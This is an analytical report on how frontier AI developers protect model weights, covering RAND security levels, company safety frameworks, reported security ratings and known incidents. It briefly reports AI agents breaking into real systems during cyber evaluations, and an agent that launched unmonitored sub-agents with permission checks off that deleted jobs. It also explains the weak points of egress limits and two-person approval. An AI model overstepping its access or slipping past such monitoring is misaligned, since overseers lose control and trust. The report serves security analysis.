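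Thiergart and colleagues ask whether encryption could make a long-distance link safe enough against a leading state, even with several devices in a row. If it can't, they speculatively suggest training in which the sites work separately and synchronize once a day by carrying drives between them. Nobody knows yet how much this would slow a frontier run or weaken the resulting model. Without such a method, the power a developer can bring to one site limits the size of the model it could train at SL5.

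### What SL5 would cost

Sella Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo knows the requirements well as first author of RAND's 2024 report, but the estimate is only an order of magnitude and doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of a big AI data center that a developer might build anyway. There seems to be no other published figure. Thiergart and colleagues give no costs, and there appear to be no public estimates of the cost of running an SL5 site, adding the chip features or losing research time.

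Lost research time could well be the largest of these. The draft bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. Someone studying a model's internals usually runs a few lines, looks at the result and decides what to try next. If approval takes one working day, an investigation with 20 such steps takes four weeks instead of an afternoon. Work that doesn't touch the weights can go faster, since the draft allows unreviewed code to run on confined machines elsewhere on the network.

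The draft would also slow access to outside software, because each package would have to clear the staging area. AI researchers use a great deal of freely available code, which they download when they need it and update often. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, far too much to check to this standard, so a developer would probably have to rebuild its training software in a much smaller form. In her talk, Thiergart listed how to do that within one to two years as an open problem.

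Her talk also describes staffing problems. US clearances take too long for the industry, and a very high proportion of its technical staff aren't US citizens. The strict compartments of secret government programs, in which people know only their own piece of the work, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Frontier engineers also don't want to move to a data center in the desert. The draft's remote offices are meant to get around this last problem, but each office would have to be built to the same physical standard.

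SL5 is hard to reconcile with ordinary sales, because customers can't reach any part of the network described in the draft. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5. A company could keep its most capable model internal and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centers, but it would give up whatever customers would have paid for the best one. That loss is small if internal research is worth more than sales, but otherwise it could be most of the company's revenue.

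### AI on the attacker's side

SL5 sites must withstand attackers who will be using AI by the time the sites open. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

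Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and chained them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer running the browser. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attack.

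In RAND's 2024 ratings, a ready stock of zero-days was largely an advantage of states. A criminal syndicate with unrestricted access to a model like Astra could produce its own as needed, so the gap between criminals and intelligence agencies may already be closing for this attack vector.

AI is spreading a hacking skill that once distinguished states, but not most of their physical and human methods. A model can write a persuasive email to an employee, but it doesn't give a gang the legal power to intercept a phone company's traffic, an agent in a chip factory, or decades of accumulated access. Developers will therefore need SL4 and SL5 defenses against ordinary hacking to stop more attackers than RAND expected, and states will have the new tools as well as their old ones.

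How fast this happens depends on who can use the models. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. In tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has further filters to catch what gets past. A state that stole the weights would have the model without those filters and could use it to help with the next theft, which gives the state one more reason to steal them.

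The threat can also come from inside the developer. OpenAI has acknowledged that the AI agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems in July were running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations at the time. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a kind of insider, and at SL5 such a model would be inside the enclave that holds the weights. Many of the defenses against spies would also constrain it, but the draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat.

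### The Warner account

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on June 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was speaking at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), and attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The account is therefore secondhand, and none of the four witnesses, who came from a trade association and three policy institutes, represented the NSA.

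Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports a narrower version from an unnamed US official, who said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies. The official added that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

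Warner's words spread after *The Economist* quoted them, and some readers took them to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article and regretted leaving out caveats. Joshi thought that reading the claim literally would be a mistake and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

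The official's version is safer to rely on, and it still matters because classified systems use many of the measures that the SL5 draft borrows, and Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some of them. But testers who work for a network's owner can probably start from inside it, whereas a foreign attacker must first get past its isolation. The test is therefore a reason to distrust the software behind the isolation, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can get an attacker past it.

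### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They hold the source code, they can search it before anyone else sees it, and fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker. The Mythos test was a defensive exercise, and OpenAI is reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers.

Nevo expects new tools to help attackers sooner than defenders, because attackers can try them on existing flaws right away. Defenders have to evaluate a tool, get approval, and then install each fix on critical systems without breaking them. A large company may learn of flaws much faster than it can repair them, and an attacker needs only a few that are still open.

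Defenders can also lose access to AI models they use. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, including Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all customers. Finley reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders objected. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. If they are right, restricting one company's model deprives careful defenders of a tool while attackers can still use substitutes.

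Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the kind of network. An ordinary corporate network has old software, many suppliers and constant changes, so AI is likely to help attackers more there, at least for the next few years. A Weight Enclave has as little software as possible, and the developer approves all of it in advance. The developer could use AI to search that small amount of code thoroughly for flaws before any of it runs, and an outsider would have trouble getting a copy to study.

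Hardware flaws can be harder to fix than software flaws. If someone uses an AI model to find a flaw in the circuits that a chip uses to verify its code, the developer may not be able to fix it with an update, and replacing the chips could mean waiting years for a new design.

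## What developers have promised about weight security

None of the safety frameworks published by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commits the developer to reaching SL5. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and the protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund that the research organization GovAI published in 2026.

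Most promises about weights depend on a capability threshold. If tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer has to protect the model's weights to a higher standard. The thresholds are based on how much harm someone could do with a model, not on how much a foreign government wants it. A state might want a model for its commercial or military value well before the model crosses any threshold, while the developer has promised only baseline security.

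The table compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Each company can rewrite its own framework, so the last column shows only how firm the wording is.

| Framework | Attackers covered | Trigger | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025, ASL-3 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to weight systems, untargeted state campaigns | Significant help to people with basic training in making weapons of mass destruction, or the ability to replace an entry-level researcher | Required; otherwise interim measures, or deleting the weights |
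| Anthropic, May 2025, ASL-4 | States | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Required as a minimum, but largely undefined |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | As for ASL-3 in its own plan; states in its advice to the industry | Known chemical or biological weapons for ASL-3; novel ones, or automated AI research, for roughly SL4 | ASL-3 protections promised, SL4 only recommended |
| Google, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at "Security Level 2+"; states only at SL4 | Weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation for 2+; AI research for SL3 and SL4 | Recommended for the whole field, with exceptions |
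| OpenAI, April 2025 | "External and internal adversaries", not specified further | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Required at High; at Critical, development halts until OpenAI sets a standard |

### Who counts as an attacker at ASL-3

The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, is the most detailed of these promises. It covers weight theft by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques such as mass phishing.

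Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment excludes states that specifically target the company, whether they use new methods of attack or compromise an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks around zero-days. In RAND's terms, Anthropic doesn't promise under ASL-3 to stop any OC4 or OC5 operation directed at it.

Anthropic's reason is that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense for the danger that triggers the standard, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can bring a novice up to a basic level. But the same state might want the model for hacking or to help train better models, and the argument doesn't cover those uses.

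Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic's standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Since then it has excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, a term that Anthropic defines in a footnote by access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to them or can request it for a limited time, so the standard does not cover theft by an engineer who works with the weights every day.

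ASL-3 doesn't commit a developer to stopping the people who could most easily copy the weights. RAND's SL3 requires protection against a disgruntled senior researcher, so ASL-3 is the weaker commitment, although their similar names make them easy to confuse.

Anthropic (2026) describes the revision as minor in its log of policy versions. The revision took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. In the changelog of its later policy, Anthropic explains that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a general method of tricking the model is more likely to cause this than theft is. It adds that few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. For the threshold on automated research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require theft.

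One employee can be enough to leak a model's weights. Once someone posts them online, anyone can get an unguarded copy, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic may be right that such a leak is unlikely, but the damage could be large even if few people are able to cause it.

Anthropic has planned some defenses even against threats that it treats as out of scope. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included replacing permanent access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague has to approve, using decoy weights, and sweeping its offices for hidden devices. All of these would hinder a malicious engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would be enough.

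The 2025 policy also contained a rare public figure for security investment. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work in security or closely related areas, or 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. The 2026 policy has no such figure.

If a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had it, the company could use an interim measure that met the standard, such as an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

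### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to prevent theft by states. The company never fully specified ASL-4, but Williams and Freund equate its security standard with RAND's SL4.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In the July 2026 version, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the second column, at two thresholds. The first is reached when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second when a model can either replace all of Anthropic's researchers at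 competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

At the research threshold, Anthropic's own security plan is to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, which explore unusual ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's log, it had launched these projects by April 2, 2026. It also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. These records would help against insiders, whom ASL-3 addresses only lightly. Anthropic has promised to do the moonshot research but not to achieve a particular result, so it could complete every project and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its weights.

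Anthropic's recommendation may be too weak for its aim. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves have the backing of a top-tier state. It thinks this would probably take about SL4, but RAND designed SL4 to stop a leading state's standard operations and reserved SL5 for the operations that state prioritizes most. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a candidate for top priority. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic had acknowledged that such a model might need more than ASL-4.

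In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer would be safer if all of them took a burdensome step, but one that acts alone bears the burden without getting most of the benefit. It argues that if one developer paused to build better protections and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for a company to meet alone.

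Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community to show how hard the higher levels would be. This only partly supports Anthropic's case, because the promise it withdrew was for at least SL4, which RAND expected to be very disruptive but didn't put in the same category as SL5. The quotation is relevant mainly because the old policy left open a requirement above ASL-4.

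### The promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic commits to do more in certain circumstances. The first two commitments concern models that cross the automated research threshold.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay its own model until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's measure that clearly reduces risk and that it could adopt at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

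These conditions leave out what may be the most likely case. If Anthropic and two competitors are about level, and one competitor is careless about security while the other two developers have excellent security, neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all its competitors are careful. Security is hard to observe from outside, because companies keep the details of their defenses secret for good reason. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

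### Whether Anthropic dropped a promise as it came due

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two research thresholds. The higher threshold would have required security against states. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic withdrew an expensive promise when it could foresee having to keep it.

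Anthropic more or less agrees about the timing, since it said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". There is no public evidence that it had already crossed the ASL-4 threshold, so it changed a future obligation rather than openly breaching a current one. Williams and Freund also point to a footnote in the old policy that weakened the obligation by letting Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

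They describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections that it could relax if others fell short, and now it begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. For a developer in a close race, the two rules might produce the same security in the end, but under the old rule Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception, which would have given outsiders an obvious reason to ask why.

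Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to favor it on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody will keep. They also see a perverse incentive in the old policy, because a company that faces heavy burdens for crossing a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself.

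Those gains in openness don't replace a duty to secure the weights. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Anthropic could have kept that promise whatever its competitors did, and outsiders could have checked it far more easily than a security level.

### Google's Security Level 2+

Google uses RAND's security levels to describe its aims but doesn't adopt RAND's lists of measures. It has also added Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to SL2. The extra measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, exercises that simulate attacks by advanced hackers, and round-the-clock searches for intruders.

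Those are roughly the attackers that SL3 has to stop, yet Google treats SL3 as a higher level. The main differences are that SL3 may add stronger barriers to moving data out and measures to prevent one person from reaching sensitive systems alone. A company at 2+ could therefore watch a trusted engineer closely and still leave them able to copy the weights.

Google recommends 2+ for models that could cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. On weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have too few resources to steal it. Google overlooks the possibility that a better-resourced group could steal the model and then leak or sell it. On cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it thinks automated defenses will limit the harm and that higher security would slow innovation too much.

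Google's framework has no higher tier for cyber ability. It would still recommend only 2+ for a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, unless the model also crossed a threshold for AI research. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed these recommendations.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework goes further for AI research, recommending SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team improving AI. It stresses that the whole field must take on SL4 together, and that otherwise its security recommendations are "of limited social utility".

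Suppose five developers have equally good models and a state has a 20% chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. The state's chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the state's chance falls only to 61%. If all five cut their risk to 5%, it falls to 23%.

The result depends on the models being equally good. If one developer is well ahead, a copy of a rival's model is a poor substitute, and cutting the leader's risk from 20% to 5% reduces the state's chance of getting the best model by 15 percentage points. The argument therefore supports common standards, but it is a weak excuse for a leading developer not to improve its own security. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead fits this reasoning, and Google's framework has no equivalent.

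Google can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer justified its security by comparison with the others, none would have to improve.

### Other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state thief. Microsoft aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and said more dangerous models would probably need physical limits on outgoing bandwidth, as in RAND's SL4. Amazon promised to prevent unauthorized access to the weights of any model that reached its critical threshold, but named no class of attacker. Meta promised to stop developing any critical-risk model and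 to protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition lets Meta decide how much protection is worth paying for.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download those weights, so promises to prevent theft would matter only for the models the companies keep private.

### OpenAI's threshold, and what happened when a model reached it

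OpenAI requires a list of security practices for models with High capability, including several layers of defense, access only for those who need it, staff on call at all hours, and independent audits. These practices are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't link them to any attacker or to RAND's scale, so a company could follow all of them and end up at SL2, SL3 or somewhere between. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these" and that the framework lacks accountability.

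OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, is a little more concrete. It lists encryption of stored and transmitted weights, approval by more than one person, limits on the rate of access, and restrictions on outgoing connections, but it doesn't name an attacker either.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would halt further development at the next threshold, Critical, until it had specified security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard when it wrote the framework in April 2025, so the rule postponed defining one until a model's capabilities made it urgent.

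On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It introduced stronger protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments and more monitoring, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The announcement didn't specify which attackers these controls should stop.

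According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the pause delayed two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Many research jobs also remained paused until they could meet the tougher security standard. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model two days later.

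OpenAI paused only some of the work. That satisfied the rule if the controls it introduced in August met the framework's Critical standard, but OpenAI itself judged whether they did. The episode is still some evidence that a written threshold can make a company spend time and money on security. It also shows the drawback of leaving the standard undefined, because OpenAI had to decide how much security was enough while a finished product was waiting for release.

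OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so it still hasn't specified in its public promise whether its security should be able to stop a state.

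## What security developers appear to have now

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders. No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its RAND level, so this report is the closest available substitute for a public rating.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the security reviews. A Greek account, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026), gives the same rating and number of sources. Both retell one newspaper story, so their agreement confirms only what the newspaper printed. Reuters couldn't verify the story.

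A company just below SL3 has at least one weakness that a good criminal group or a disgruntled researcher could probably use. Faisal takes the "just below" rating to mean that both companies can keep out cybercriminals, but that would follow only from a rating at SL3.

Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has examined how both companies protect themselves and told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She gave this lower estimate on the record, although she may have relied on the same reviews as the unnamed sources. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow the companies'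 research.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. She thinks they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". Her view of their effort is informed, but it doesn't show where either company falls on the scale.

Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism, and it is a reason to widen the range in both directions. Outside reviewers can miss defenses that a company keeps secret, but they can also miss a badly configured server or an exception somebody made for a hurried team, so the objection doesn't show that the rating is too low.

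### What the different kinds of evidence are worth

The best evidence of a developer's security would be a published test in which a skilled outside team, with full access, tried to steal the weights from everywhere they are stored. Without such a test, the most reliable evidence is probably a company's admission of weakness, since a developer has little reason to tell customers that a foreign government could steal its weights. Warnings to investors are weaker evidence, because companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

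A break-in is also strong but narrow evidence. It proves that one defense failed once, but doesn't show how well the defenses behind it would have held up. Outside reviews cover more but are less certain, and the opinions of well-placed people are about as informative as what they have seen.

A company's list of its own security measures shows what it has installed, but not whether those measures work. In a different area of safety, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all of the contractors who rate its models' answers, about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months.

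### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic seems to have published more about its weight security than any other frontier developer. In May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed the standard. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it expected its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

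The most recent account is an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, goes through the ten controls in that appendix:

- limits on outgoing data (egress limits)
- approval by two people for access to weights
- machines that run only approved programs
- physical security keys for logging in
- checks that the device someone is using is an authorized one
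- restrictions on where in the cloud data may be stored
- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- automatic refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations

Several of these go beyond SL2. Two-person approval is on RAND's SL3 list, and limits on outgoing data become central at SL4, although RAND wants hardware to enforce them at that level. The ten controls don't include some other SL3 measures, such as decoys or an interface that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. Their absence from the list is only weak evidence that Anthropic lacks them, because it has many more controls than it describes.

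The redactions are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. It has a good reason, since publishing the exceptions would help thieves. But outsiders can't tell whether, for example, two-person approval covers everyone or only some teams. If the six were chosen at random, the chance that neither the egress limits nor two-person approval has a redacted caveat would be 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%.

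In the appendix, Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop them. This admission nearly rules out SL4 for Anthropic, because it comes from the people who know its defenses best. It is much weaker evidence about competitors, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems, and a company that has fallen short has some interest in believing that everyone else has too.

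Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' skills are improving faster than defenses. It is blocking easier ways to copy a model's abilities, such as collecting large numbers of its answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Some of this account is already out of date. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the report covers events only up to July 15, 2026, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't. The rating applies only to Anthropic's stronger models. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* still placed Claude Sonnet 4 under the company's lower standard, ASL-2.

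A developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released. Anthropic has no current plans to release a model it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model doesn't have to be on customer-facing servers around the world, which removes one of the main ways to reach it. Staff and AI agents inside the company can still use it, so the remaining danger comes more from insiders and stolen accounts.

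### How egress limits and two-person approval work

These are probably the two most important controls on Anthropic's list, because they can still work after an attacker has broken in.

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the protected network. All traffic from the servers that hold the weights has to pass through a few gateways at the network's edge, which count the data and slow or block it above the cap. The gateways can also raise an alarm when a machine sends more than usual or contacts an unfamiliar address. A thief then has to copy the weights out slowly over months or risk an alarm. Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" in 2025.

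But the developer sometimes has to move the weights itself. Copying a 2-terabyte model to a new data center in an hour requires about 4.4 gigabits per second, thousands of times more than a tight limit would allow. The developer must therefore have a way to make exceptions, and an attacker who can use it doesn't need to defeat the limit.

Two-person approval can protect model weights when an engineer needs an exception to the usual access restrictions. The engineer states the purpose and the time required, and a second authorized person reviews the request. The system issues a temporary credential only after both have signed, and the credential expires when the job should be done. Neither a thief with one stolen account nor a dishonest engineer acting alone can then get access.

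The rule that a second person must approve access to the weights fails if the two people collude, or if the second person approves everything. Someone who receives 40 requests a day from trusted colleagues is unlikely to investigate each one. Automated access is a more serious gap, because thousands of servers have to load the weights without waiting for a human. An attacker who can impersonate one of the programs that do this, or who administers the approval system, may not need anyone's approval. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires two independent layers of security partly for this reason, but the layers offer little protection if one administrator can switch off both.

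### OpenAI's controls for Astra

OpenAI has disclosed less. Its main public statement on the subject this year came in August, when it announced stricter controls for Astra and paused the internal work that didn't yet meet them.

If many research jobs had to pause until they could comply, then much of OpenAI's work on its most capable model had been running under weaker security until August 2026. The company was evidently willing to lose research time to fix this, and few developers have shown the same willingness. But OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which attackers the new requirements are meant to stop, so they could fit anything from a thorough SL2 to most of SL3.

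The *Financial Times* rating came four months later. Either the controls had brought OpenAI only to about SL3, or the reviewers were describing its security at an earlier time. The published accounts don't date the reviews, so both explanations are plausible. There is no reason in either case to think that OpenAI has reached SL4, which requires specialized hardware and extensive rebuilding.

OpenAI has also strengthened its physical security. Constantin reports that the company has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separated private meeting rooms from public ones (*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run its corporate security since August 2025. These steps suggest that OpenAI now takes espionage seriously, though experienced hires need time and authority to change how a company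 works.

### What the known incidents reached

No publicly known incident at OpenAI or Anthropic reached the weights of a frontier model. The known incidents still give some idea of how hard it is to get into the surrounding systems and how the companies find out when someone has.

The oldest incident took place in early 2023, when an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder took details about the design of the company's technology but didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The breach is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights today, but it shows that an intruder can steal know-how from a discussion forum without reaching the weights.

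In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological weapons requests. They could query the model but couldn't copy it, and they didn't reach customer data.

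Anthropic contained the access quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks. SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the developer's own, and here it clearly didn't, at least for access to the models.

Another Anthropic incident may be more worrying for weight security, though no outsider was involved. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring covered none of them, and one deleted many other jobs.

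Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents because of the deletions, which a thief copying files would not have made. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

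In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The company called this partly "a failure of operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It found the cases only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

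The models attacked outside systems, so the episode isn't direct evidence of how secure the weights are. But it does make it harder to assume that Anthropic would promptly notice strange activity in places it isn't watching closely. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully answered which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer would reveal a good deal about how secure the weights are.

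*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of one of Anthropic's Claude models. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they were working within a bug-hunting program. Companies run such programs so that friendly hackers find holes first, so a successful entry is partly a sign that the program works. Still, the group was much smaller than an OC3 team of ten, and it got in a month after OpenAI had tightened security for Astra. No public evidence indicates that the researchers got near the weights.

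Researchers at the security startup Cathedral had a comparable success against Anthropic. They said their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules for such research, which Cathedral denied.

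If the weights really could not be reached from those business systems, Anthropic's division of its network worked. Cathedral's agents may also not have tried to go further. Either way, internal messages would be useful to a state because they show who has access to what and who might be unhappy enough to approach.

In the last incident, on October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone can't capture two terabytes of weights, but it could record discussions of plans, security arrangements or algorithmic insights. If the accusation is true, an employee with ordinary access got a device into one of the most sensitive rooms in the company. The routine sweeps in RAND's SL3 benchmark are meant to find such devices.

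All of the known outside attackers had modest resources, and several still gained some access. A state would have more people, more patience and a supply of zero-days, so it could presumably do the same. These incidents don't show whether it could then reach the weights, because none of them tested the inner defenses.

### Whether Anthropic met its own standard in the cloud

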